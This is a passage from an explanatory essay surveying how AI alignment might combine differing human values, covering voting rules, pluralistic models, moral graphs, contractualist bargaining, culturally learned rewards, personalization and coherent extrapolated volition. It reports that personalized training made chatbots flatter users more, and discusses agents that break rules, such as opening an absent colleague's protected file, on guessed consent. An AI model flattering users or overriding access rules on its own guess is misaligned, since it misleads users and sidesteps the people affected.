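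Arrow's theorem shows that a developer who wants one consistent ranking from unrestricted rankings has to give something up, and the developer should be able to say what. It doesn't show that combining people's values is hopeless, or that all rules are equally bad. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for preference learning.

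Some newer training methods combine preferences differently. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects one of them, Nash learning from human feedback, to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule selects a random mixture of options that no other option would beat in a majority vote. It would pick A every time in the example with 100 raters, and each option a third of the time in the cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning among several methods with more explicit aggregation rules, but notes that some of the links to voting theory are not yet settled practice.

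### Choosing how much the worst-off count

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules that a designer can adjust with one number, α. The designer first estimates how good an outcome is for each of n people, as u₁ to uₙ, and then maximises

W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α rises, people who do badly count for more, and as α approaches infinity, only the worst-off person matters. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the rule multiplies all n people's values together and takes the nth root.

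In the grain example, suppose an outcome is worth 100 to someone who gets exactly the share they favour, and 1 less for every point of difference. The best share then depends on α:

| α | Family keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 47% |
| No limit | 55% |

The first row is the median and the last is the worst-case midpoint. Someone who thinks the majority should prevail and someone who wants to protect the smallest society can therefore argue about a single number. Most training methods don't allow that, but the formula doesn't determine which number is right. It also requires values that mean the same thing for everyone, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that people's reported values may not be comparable. If a point matters more to a hungry family than to a well-fed one, the result in every row could change.

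### Showing, steering and matching

A chatbot doesn't always need to give a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers from a particular point of view when asked to. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

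Suppose a user asks how much of its surplus a family should keep. An Overton model would describe all four shares and the case for each. A steerable model, if told to answer like people in the third society, would give 60%. A distributional model would answer 20% in six out of ten conversations and 90% in one out of twenty.

The Overton model works well for advice, since users can weigh the arguments and decide for themselves, but it doesn't specify which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a designer might poll people and include only answers with a minimum level of support. A 10% threshold would remove the last society's view from the answer, while a 5% threshold would keep it. A low threshold can make a fringe opinion look as credible as a well-supported one, though the model could reduce this problem by showing how much support each answer has. Whoever sets the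 threshold has a lot of power over what users hear, and users would probably never notice the omissions.

Steering avoids compromise between groups but can hide disagreement inside them. A model that answers for "the third society" treats its members as if they all thought alike. Someone also has to decide which points of view are available, since few developers would let users steer a model towards racial hatred.

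A distributional model preserves minority views in proportion to how many people hold them. This is useful for predicting survey results, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. It makes less sense for advice, because a user who asks once gets a single view, chosen at random. A harmful opinion that 5% of people hold would also appear in 5% of answers unless the developer excluded it.

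A model can match a population's overall views while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour some option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures correctly predicts 50% support overall but is off by 60 points for each group. They argue that a claim of pluralism should therefore state whose preferences define success and which of the three aims the model is meant to achieve. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both clearly enough to classify, and none tested whether a model covered the range of views within a country or a smaller group.

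The usual training that turns language models into assistants seems to make their answers less varied. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training, using survey questions and a measure of distance that is 0 when two sets of answers match perfectly. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance from Japanese people's answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance between the two countries' own answers is 0.26. Almost all the models tested moved further from people's answers. These are old models, but the cause the researchers suggest would affect newer ones too. Training on text teaches a model to produce each answer about as often as people write it, whereas training on preferences rewards whichever answer scores best.

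Developers can instead train a model to present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single small model. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers.

None of this helps much when a machine has to act, because even if it can describe four ways to divide a harvest, it can use only one of them on a given sack of grain.

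### A graph of wiser values

Votes and scores record what people prefer but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two groups that disagree about free speech. One may value it because it helps people find the truth, while the other worries about dignity and safety. The groups could debate these reasons, but a preference ranking shows only that one group puts free speech above moderation and the other puts it below.

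In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the reasons. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked each how a chatbot should answer one of three users: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, or someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

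The process had four main steps:

1. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and wrote the result on a "values card". If someone began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own life.
2. The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
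4. If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the result a moral graph.

To find the leading values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that also score highly. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, D benefits from both judgements. In an ordinary vote, D would get no credit from the people who compared only A and B.

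This can help people with relevant experience. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, though it concerns one value on one question.

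The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same proportion thought their value's final position was fair, even if others had judged another value wiser. Participants also rated the process higher than separate groups rated voting on statements of the kind used in Collective Constitutional AI.

In the grain example, interviewers might find that people who favour 20% want nobody in the village to go hungry, while those who favour 90% want their children to survive a bad year. Both groups might agree that it is wiser to fill whichever store is closest to running out. The method can settle disagreements like this, where people care about compatible things or live in different circumstances.

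The method has more trouble with people who understand each other and still disagree. One participant wrote that life is sacred to God and that the girl would be committing murder by having an abortion. The leading value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which the chatbot should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues treat this as progress from ideology to an underlying value, and most participants whose values ranked below a "wiser" one endorsed the wiser one. But the participant claimed that abortion kills someone, and a value about the girl's personal growth leaves that claim out. The interview is designed to turn political claims into personal ones, so some of the agreement may come from changing the question.

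The researchers also left out about 4% of conflicts, where they could find no value that both sides considered wiser, and ignored the arrows in one small cycle. They say the method can't resolve questions that are really about who wins and who loses, and suggest voting or separate models for those.

The arrows rest on little evidence. The 500 participants read three stories each, giving 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. A random sample of 15 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants a story in which someone moves the opposite way would help measure this effect.

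Participants supplied the values and judged which were wiser, but the researchers chose the questions, defined "value" and "wiser", and decided to use PageRank. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether people would like the result. Three of the researchers later helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, which describes this whole approach to modelling values as "still mostly theoretical".

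### Principles that people could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel argues that even if philosophers found the true moral theory, they could not expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people can disagree about how to live. Building a powerful machine around one group's theory would impose it on all the others. He therefore asks which principles for AI people could fairly agree on while keeping their own values.

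One way to turn many people's values into a single target is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. One person might oppose torture because they believe human life is sacred, and another because torture causes suffering. Both can accept a machine that refuses to help torturers without agreeing on whose reason is better.

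Such agreement can be weaker than it looks. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The review found that the guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and required. For example, one person may think a system is fair if it treats everyone by the same procedure, while another may also care who ends up better off. Private companies wrote more of the guidelines than any other type of organisation, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of a consensus.

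He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. This removes one source of bias, because people can't favour their own society if they don't know which it is. But it doesn't settle the argument about α, because the economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil would maximise the average person's welfare, whereas Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. In the grain example, someone behind the veil has a 5% chance of belonging to the society with the worst harvests, and has to decide how much to give up in the other 95% of cases to protect themselves against that one.

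### Simulated bargains

Asking everyone to negotiate every decision would be too slow. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, propose that a machine should estimate what people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when more is at stake.

One proposed ideal is an agreement between rational people with full information and unlimited time. One way to define this agreement, from the mathematician John Nash, is as the arrangement that maximizes the product of each person's gains compared with having no agreement. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero.

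The machine can approximate this ideal in several ways. It can bring the affected people together, simulate a negotiation between them, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or follow an existing rule. It chooses the method m with the best expected result after subtracting its cost:

maximise E[product of gains under m − cost of m]

Usually, following the rule is enough. A town may forbid noise after 10 pm, but if all the neighbours are at a New Year's Eve party and want it to continue, enforcing the rule would help nobody. A machine that treated the rule as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement could make an exception.

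Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an absent colleague's protected file. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models that reasoned from rules did badly on these hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but produced the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods were almost as accurate and produced less text.

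The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought the people involved would accept. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow this style of reasoning, but not that real colleagues would be happy to have their files opened. A machine that guesses what people would consent to, instead of asking them, can also guess wrong, and its mistakes may be hard to notice because nobody was present to object.

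Under Nash's rule, people also keep whatever advantages they bring to the negotiation. Suppose two villages can build a canal together and gain 100 sacks of grain a year. If neither can gain anything alone, the rule gives each 50. If the first village could build a smaller canal by itself and gain 40 sacks, it gets 70 and the second gets 30. Each gets 30 more than it would without an agreement, but the first village ends up with more because it started with an advantage. People who object to this want a different starting point, and the designer has to choose one before the bargaining begins.

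In the grain example, the outcome depends almost entirely on the starting point. If each society can keep its own rule, any single share for all four would leave at least three further from what they want. Rational negotiators would refuse a common rule unless it gave them something they could not get separately, such as a shared store that uses one society's good harvest to cover another's failed one.

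## Learning a separate set of values for each community

If the four grain societies don't have to act together, a machine could let each keep its own rule, and everybody would get the share they favour. Some researchers think value learning should usually work this way. They want AI systems to learn a community's values as a child does, by watching and taking part, without first working out what all humans value.

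In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of the idea by asking whether a system could learn how generous a group is from how its members play a video game, then apply that knowledge in other settings.

### Onions in a shared kitchen

The game was a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two chefs work on opposite sides of a divided kitchen. A chef makes soup by putting three onions in a pot, and earns 10 points for each soup delivered in a 60-second round. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further. The chef on the left can put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides. This saves the chef on the right a trip, but takes time the chef on the left could have spent cooking.

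The participants were 300 adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played on the easy side in the first and third rounds and on the hard side in the second. Their partner was a computer program, though they didn't know this. When the program had the hard side, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants shared about one onion for every four soups they delivered (0.24 per soup), and White participants shared about one for every seven (0.14). *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports this gap as 0.40 of a standard deviation. If sharing followed a bell curve, a random Latino participant would share more than a random White one about 61% of the time. The earlier version also reports that gender, age, race and politics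 together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

Culture may not explain the whole gap. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and gender and political leaning also seemed to affect how much people shared. Helping also didn't reduce participants' pay, because they received the same $2 however many soups they delivered.

In the second round, the researchers randomly gave half the participants a partner who put onions on the bridge for them, and the other half a partner who never did. People who had received help roughly doubled their own sharing in the third round, while the rest hardly changed. By then the difference between the Latino and White groups was no longer statistically significant. People in every community may share more after someone has helped them, and a system that recorded only how much each group shared at the start would miss this.

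### From onions to money

To recover each group's rewards, Oliveira and colleagues took 2,958 short sequences from the first round. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in a pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended on the bridge. The reward function scored every moment of the game using 18 numbers, which included the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion. Inverse reinforcement learning adjusted the scores until a simulated chef who maximised them behaved like the real players. The researchers did this separately for the two groups, and also for two sets of sequences, one in which the player always shared and one in which the player never shared.

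They then divided the average reward for sharing an onion by the average reward for cooking with it. The ratio was highest for the chef that always shared, followed by the chefs trained on Latino players, then White players, then players who never shared. The reward function learned from Latino players also assigned a higher value to the other chef having an onion.

A program that copied each group's average behaviour would also have reproduced this difference, but learned rewards can apply in new situations. The researchers tested the learned rewards, without further training, in six new kitchens, some of which made sharing easier and some harder. The chef trained on Latino players valued sharing more in all six.

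They also tried a task with money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses, and the agent lost a point whenever its own balance reached zero. Having money was worth 1 to the agent. The poorer agent having money was worth 0.27 under the Latino rewards and 0.08 under the White ones, so the agent with the Latino rewards donated more often.

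This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers did the hard part of applying a value in a new setting themselves. To move from onions to money, they decided by hand that "the other chef has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource". They also didn't ask Latino and White people to play the donation game, so the prediction is untested. People's generosity can depend on the setting. Oliveira and colleagues cite a finding that Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

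Testing two groups in one country can show that the method detects a modest difference in one kind of behaviour, but not that it would work for communities whose values differ in kind. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused generous offers in the ultimatum game. If an unrequested gift creates an awkward debt, an onion left on the bridge may be unwelcome, and none of the 18 numbers would represent that. Even if a system learns like a child, somebody has to decide what it should take into account.

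### Morality without a shared core

Oliveira and colleagues want separate baselines because cultures differ. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no common morality beneath those differences for a machine to find.

Their theory is about how people know what is appropriate. People repeat many behaviours mainly because others did so before them. They also have customary ways of showing approval and disapproval, which the theory calls sanctions. A behaviour becomes a norm when the customary sanctions among strangers in a community encourage it. In the first grain society, a family that kept 30% of its surplus might get cold looks from its neighbours, and its children would learn the rule from those looks.

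Norms of this kind depend on context, are often arbitrary and can change quickly. People usually follow them without thinking and can't always put them into words. For example, few people could state how close to stand to someone in conversation, but most notice when a stranger stands too close. Leibo and colleagues conclude that no single standard could suit every use of AI, since swearing may be acceptable from an AI that helps write comedy but not from one that helps a kindergarten teacher.

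One argument against a shared core of values comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished "thick" moralities, full of local detail, from the "thin" one that might remain after removing everything cultures disagree about. People feel it as strongly when someone breaks a purely local rule as when someone breaks a rule that other cultures share, and they can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart. According to this argument, people therefore don't build a local morality on top of a universal one. A morality acceptable to everyone would have to be thin, if it existed at all.

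This argument relies too heavily on how morality feels to show what it contains. Many English words came from French, though most speakers can't tell which. Similarly, people may share rules without knowing it, and Curry and colleagues' study of 60 societies suggests that many societies approve of the same seven behaviours. Leibo and colleagues also point out that even preventing AI from killing everyone is a controversial goal, because some people would rather spend the money on other things. But hardly anyone in that dispute wants everyone to die, so the disagreement is about priorities.

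The argument is stronger against the idea that a machine could start from shared rules and work out the rest. The four grain societies share one principle, but a machine couldn't derive any of their rules from it. This weaker conclusion is enough to support separate baselines.

Leibo and colleagues think laws, courts and customs for settling conflicts hold societies together even when their members want different things. They propose that a company build a general model with basic safeguards, which communities could copy and adapt. A community could write rules for its copy, train it, or let it learn from members' complaints and moderators' past decisions.

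A system that learns from complaints can be manipulated. Users of the chatbot Tay coordinated to teach it offensive language, which is why Leibo and colleagues suggest testing newly learned norms before a system acts on them. Most members of a community may also leave the work of correcting a shared chatbot to others, since it takes effort and everyone benefits no matter who does it, in which case the chatbot would learn the values of whoever enjoys correcting it.

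### Groups nobody named in advance

A system that learns from a community needs to know who belongs to it. Researchers often use nationality, ethnicity or language, because these are easy to record. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that this reduces culture to static categories and lists of facts, such as "Singaporeans value being on time". A model can match such a list and still misunderstand people.

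Orlowski and colleagues borrow an example from Clifford Geertz: a wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. A culturally sensitive system would have to recognize which meaning a particular user intends and respond to it. They therefore think cultural alignment is a property of individual conversations, not of a model as a whole, and that researchers should study it with ethnographic methods as well as test scores. Their criticism applies to the kitchen experiment, where "Latino" covered anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. But they don't test an alternative, and no ethnographer could observe millions of conversations. Categories may still be useful for a first guess that a system then corrects.

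Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, look for groups in people's choices. They used data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The method assumes that everybody cares about the same three values and differs only in how much. A route's score for a member of group g is

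w₁(g) × time efficiency + w₂(g) × cost efficiency + w₃(g) × comfort

where the three weights are positive and add up to 1. The algorithm puts each traveller in the group whose weights best match their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats.

More groups nearly always fit people better, and the limit is one group per person. To avoid that, the researchers looked for a high value of

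how often the two most similar groups disagree / how often the model gets its members' choices wrong

With one group, the learned values matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, compared with 81.5% for two groups and 84.5% for three. Two groups had the best ratio, but the researchers preferred three because two were hardly better than one. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost.

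The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, yet business travellers were more than twice as common in the group that valued time as among travellers overall. Shoppers were about twice as common in the group that valued low cost. This suggests that the groups are real, but that which group someone falls into may depend on the trip rather than on lasting values. The same person may pay for speed on a business trip and look for a cheap ticket at the weekend.

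Another result suggests that these travellers may have disagreed less than they seemed to. A single flexible model, fitted to everybody in place of the three-value formula, matched 96.4% of choices. Some of that may be memorisation, and the model's scores no longer corresponded to time, cost or comfort. But a formula that is too simple can make people seem to want different things when they are responding in the same way to different trips, much as the four grain societies might all be following the scarcity rule.

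The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means. This is reasonable for the price of a ticket but much less so for fairness, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to sequences of decisions and learned a way of acting for each group, but they kept this assumption and tested the extended method only in artificial environments.

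### One baseline for each person

If each person is treated as a separate group, nobody has to decide who belongs to which community. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people gain from this. Its participants were 530 people living in 52 countries who had first rated chatbots' answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary small model. Another had extra training on the pooled ratings of all 1,500 original participants. A third used the same ratings but also learned a short code for each person, which adjusted its answers. The last received a written description of the user.

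| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between personal and pooled training was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding a written description worsened the results, apparently because it led to shorter answers.

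This result may mean that people's preferences about chatbots are mostly alike. But the pooled model could also tailor its answers somewhat, because different people ask different questions. The original dataset also has only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn what is distinctive about anyone. And the experiment measured which conversations people enjoyed, so it doesn't show that their moral values are similar. Preferences did seem stable enough to learn, since 92% of participants agreed that the description of a good AI system they had written two years earlier still reflected their views.

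Both kinds of training had the unwelcome side effect of making the models flatter users more and behave more like friends, which people rewarded. When a baseline is drawn from one person's ratings, nobody else's ratings can count against the flattery.

Participants were also more comfortable with methods that use preferences people state or ratings they give (an average of 74 on a scale of 0 to 100) than with methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history (53). An AI system that silently watches a community, as a child might, could face the same resistance.

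Personal baselines work best when a choice affects only one person. A chatbot can give each user a different tone, but a family that wants everyone to contribute to a common store of grain can't achieve that with a machine that controls only the family's own grain.

### Where one community ends

For decisions that people have to make together, somebody must draw a border around each community, and where they draw it can change the result even if nobody's values change. Suppose officials put the third and fourth grain societies in one community. The average share that its families want to keep is 70%, so if the community uses the average, families in the third society keep 10 points more than they want and those in the fourth keep 20 points less. If the community uses the median instead, everyone keeps 60% and the views of the fourth society have no effect.

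Orlowski and colleagues compare culture to a fractal, a shape that reveals more detail the closer one looks. A nation contains regions, which contain villages, which contain families that disagree. The researchers would choose a limited context for each purpose, such as how people in one city talk to their doctors. This makes the task manageable, but whoever chooses the context still decides whose customs count.

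Leibo and colleagues suggest that people could often choose by joining communities whose chatbots they like and leaving the others. Economists have used a similar idea to explain how towns might compete for residents by offering different services. Leibo and colleagues' suggestion depends on people being able to leave without giving up much. Switching comedy apps is easy, but leaving a church or a village can mean losing one's friends. Leibo and colleagues admit that these ties may keep people where they are.

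Learning separate values for each community can protect minorities from being judged by everyone else's standards. Leibo and colleagues describe automated moderators that rated drag queens' posts as toxic because they contained insults, which the queens were using playfully with each other. A moderator trained by that community would be less likely to make this mistake. But the same approach can harm minorities within a community. The chefs in the kitchen experiment learned each group's average behaviour, so the chef trained on White players misrepresents every White participant who shared a lot. Splitting the community again would help those people, but it would also create more divisions and leave fewer decisions that people can make together.

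### When communities meet

Suppose someone trains a personal assistant to use racist slurs. Leibo and colleagues say that what the assistant does in private is mostly its owner's business, but that a group's norms apply as soon as it talks to anyone else. That works when both people belong to the same group, but it doesn't settle which norms apply when a woman from the last grain society marries a man from the first and their machines give different answers about how much of the harvest to keep.

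Sometimes a local rule is good enough. A driver who crosses from France into Britain changes to the left side of the road, and nobody thinks this conflicts with French values. But a local rule can't settle a dispute over a river that flows through two communities, because a dam in one takes water from the other. The communities would need a court, a treaty or a bargain to decide what their AI systems should do, and that would bring back the problem of combining values. Learning separate values still helps, because it leaves fewer questions that need a common answer and makes them easier to identify.

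### Cruelty with local approval

A system that learns local values may also learn local prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that children acquire racial biases from watching adults. They suggest filters that check what a system learns and does, and block anything discriminatory or contrary to the laws and principles of the society in which it operates. But a filter based on local law won't block cruelty that the law allows. Slavery was once legal, and many people considered it appropriate. Leibo and colleagues say that appropriate behaviour isn't always morally good.

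A filter based on outside standards would catch more, but then the community would no longer supply all of the system's values. The same is true of the plan to let communities adapt a general model, because the company that builds the model sets the basic safeguards. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They don't think there is one correct answer to whether the company should prevent this, and they suggest involving many groups in writing a policy.

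In practice, both proposals combine local values with a minimum standard that applies everywhere. Someone who denies that humanity has a shared moral core could defend the minimum as a political agreement, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but not as something every culture already accepts. Defending it as an agreement is convincing only if the negotiation includes people whom their own community may not count as members, such as slaves.

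## Whether idealised values depend on the starting group

All the baselines so far take people's values roughly as they are. A designer could instead aim for idealised values, the values people would reach with more knowledge and reflection. If a slave-owner and an abolitionist would end up agreeing, a machine could start from either, and disputes about samples, weights and borders would matter much less.

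### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", and calls working that out "extrapolation".

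A machine that extrapolated humanity's wishes would follow steps roughly like these:

1. Model people's minds in as much detail as necessary.
2. Predict what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster.
3. Discount desires that people would not want it to count. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he hated nobody, the machine ignores his desire to kill.
4. Predict how people would change one another's minds if they "had grown up farther together".
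5. Act on the wishes they would then share, and leave other matters open.

Yudkowsky describes three ways extrapolation can fail. Someone's future wishes may be unpredictable (spread), contradict one another (muddle), or be so far from what the person thinks now that nobody could explain them to that person (distance). If there is too much spread and muddle, the machine should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing.

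Yudkowsky describes a goal and leaves open how to build a machine that pursues it. He also accepts that different reasonable definitions of "volition" might lead to different stable results. The designers therefore influence the outcome even if they never mention their own values.

### Who is included

The procedure starts from everyone now alive and gives them equal weight. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers, whose values he hates. Neither side would want the other to build its own values into a machine, so both might settle for a procedure that includes everyone.

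Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, explains why the procedure leaves out animals and the dead. If living people would want to include them after reflection, the machine can add them later. But the same reasoning would let the programmers start from themselves alone, since they could add everyone else later. Arbital replies that living people can object and fight over the machine, while animals and the dead cannot. The procedure still includes small children and uncontacted tribes, partly because ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting world seems unfair.

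A commenter on the page doubted that giving every living person equal weight is an obvious point of agreement. A rich person might want weights based on current influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. They would have no need to argue over the weights if reflection led everyone to the same values.

### Where idealised wishes conflict

Under the proposal, the AI acts only where people's idealised wishes agree. The word "coherent" in the proposal's name does not mean that they must agree on everything. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then provide that protection without intervening in the choice of toppings.

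Agreement also depends on how strongly people feel, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it might stop someone from destroying all of it. He changed his mind about these rules while writing the essay, because requiring compromise from the start could make a bad first design too hard to replace.

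If the four grain societies still disagreed about the family's share after reflection, such a machine would leave their rules unchanged, which works only as long as they don't need a common rule.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect more agreement than there is now. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But hatred cancels only if it is roughly equal on both sides. If 90% of people wanted to drive out the other 10%, the smaller group's hatred might not be enough to cancel the majority's.

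Yudkowsky himself takes seriously a similar case, in which 80% of people would remain selfish even after reflection. They might permit the torture of artificial minds, or vote to exclude the other 20%. He would not build in a list of rights to prevent this, because he expects he would get some of them wrong. He suggests that a "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or shut the machine down.

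Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the machine would work out the idealised values of the people who had contributed to the project and use them to judge whether those people would approve the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes. If they would reject it, the machine would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes under which they would ignore others if they had the power to do so. It would then repeat the check and shut down after a second rejection. This may be a sensible precaution, but it gives the people who built the machine a veto, which matters only if their idealised values differ from everyone else's.

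### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky still treats the idea as what an advanced machine should ideally do, but not as a target for the first one. Arbital recommends that the first such machine perform a limited task, and that people agree in advance to try extrapolation later. Agreement should be easier before anyone knows the result, as two scientists can agree on an experiment while expecting different answers.

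In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism from Thomas Cederborg about one way of bargaining over the result. Under that method, the machine obeys one person at random if negotiations fail. Suppose that 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the heaven the others want would be good. If negotiations fail, the others can expect

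0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky said that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw wasn't smart enough to implement the proposal, and that unaided humans probably shouldn't try.

### When the starting group drops out

Let R(G) be the idealised values that a procedure reaches when it starts from group G. The choice of group makes no difference exactly when

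R(G) = R(H)

for any two groups G and H that the designer might have chosen. For practical purposes, the results need to match only on the questions the machine will act on. It isn't enough for the members of G to end up agreeing with one another. They must also reach the same values that H would have reached without them.

Suppose the four grain societies reflect together, and in each round every society moves halfway from its current position to the average. The societies at the two extremes then move like this:

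| Who counts equally | Society | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societies | First | 20% | 36.25% | 48.4% | 52.5% |
| Societies | Last | 90% | 71.25% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| People | First | 20% | 26.25% | 30.9% | 32.5% |
| People | Last | 90% | 61.25% | 39.7% | 32.5% |

Everyone ends up agreeing in both cases, but on different shares. Halving every society's distance from the average doesn't change the average, so however long the societies reflect, they only get closer to the average that the designer's weights set at the start. Leaving out a society would move the end point by the same amount as it moves the average.

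Reflection may also stop short of agreement. If each society settles halfway between its original rule and the average across societies, with each society counted equally, the first ends at 36.25% and the last at 71.25%. If they reflect only by their own principles, they could move further apart. The first society might decide that feeding every neighbour requires families to keep only 10%, while the last decides that duty to one's children requires keeping 95%. The gap between them would then grow from 70 percentage points to 85.

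The choice of starting group does not matter if all four societies follow the scarcity rule and differ only in their harvests. A machine that extrapolated the values of any one of them would find the same rule, and could work out the right share for each place. Learning more also helps when a disagreement arises because some people are wrong about the facts. But a designer needs evidence that a disagreement is of this kind before relying on reflection to remove it.

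### Carlsmith's argument about other humans

In the essay "An even deeper atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what follows if people's idealised values differ. He applies to humans an argument that people usually make about AI:

1. If a powerful agent pursues slightly wrong values as hard as it can, the future will be nearly worthless.
2. Even after reflection, other people's values will be at least slightly different from yours.
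3. A future in which another person had that much power could therefore be nearly worthless to you.

The first premise comes from Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. A machine that had learned every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Two sets of values can also support the same actions in ordinary life but very different ones at the extremes. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who notes that utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, while religious morality might lead to everyone singing praises for ever in giant jewelled cubes.

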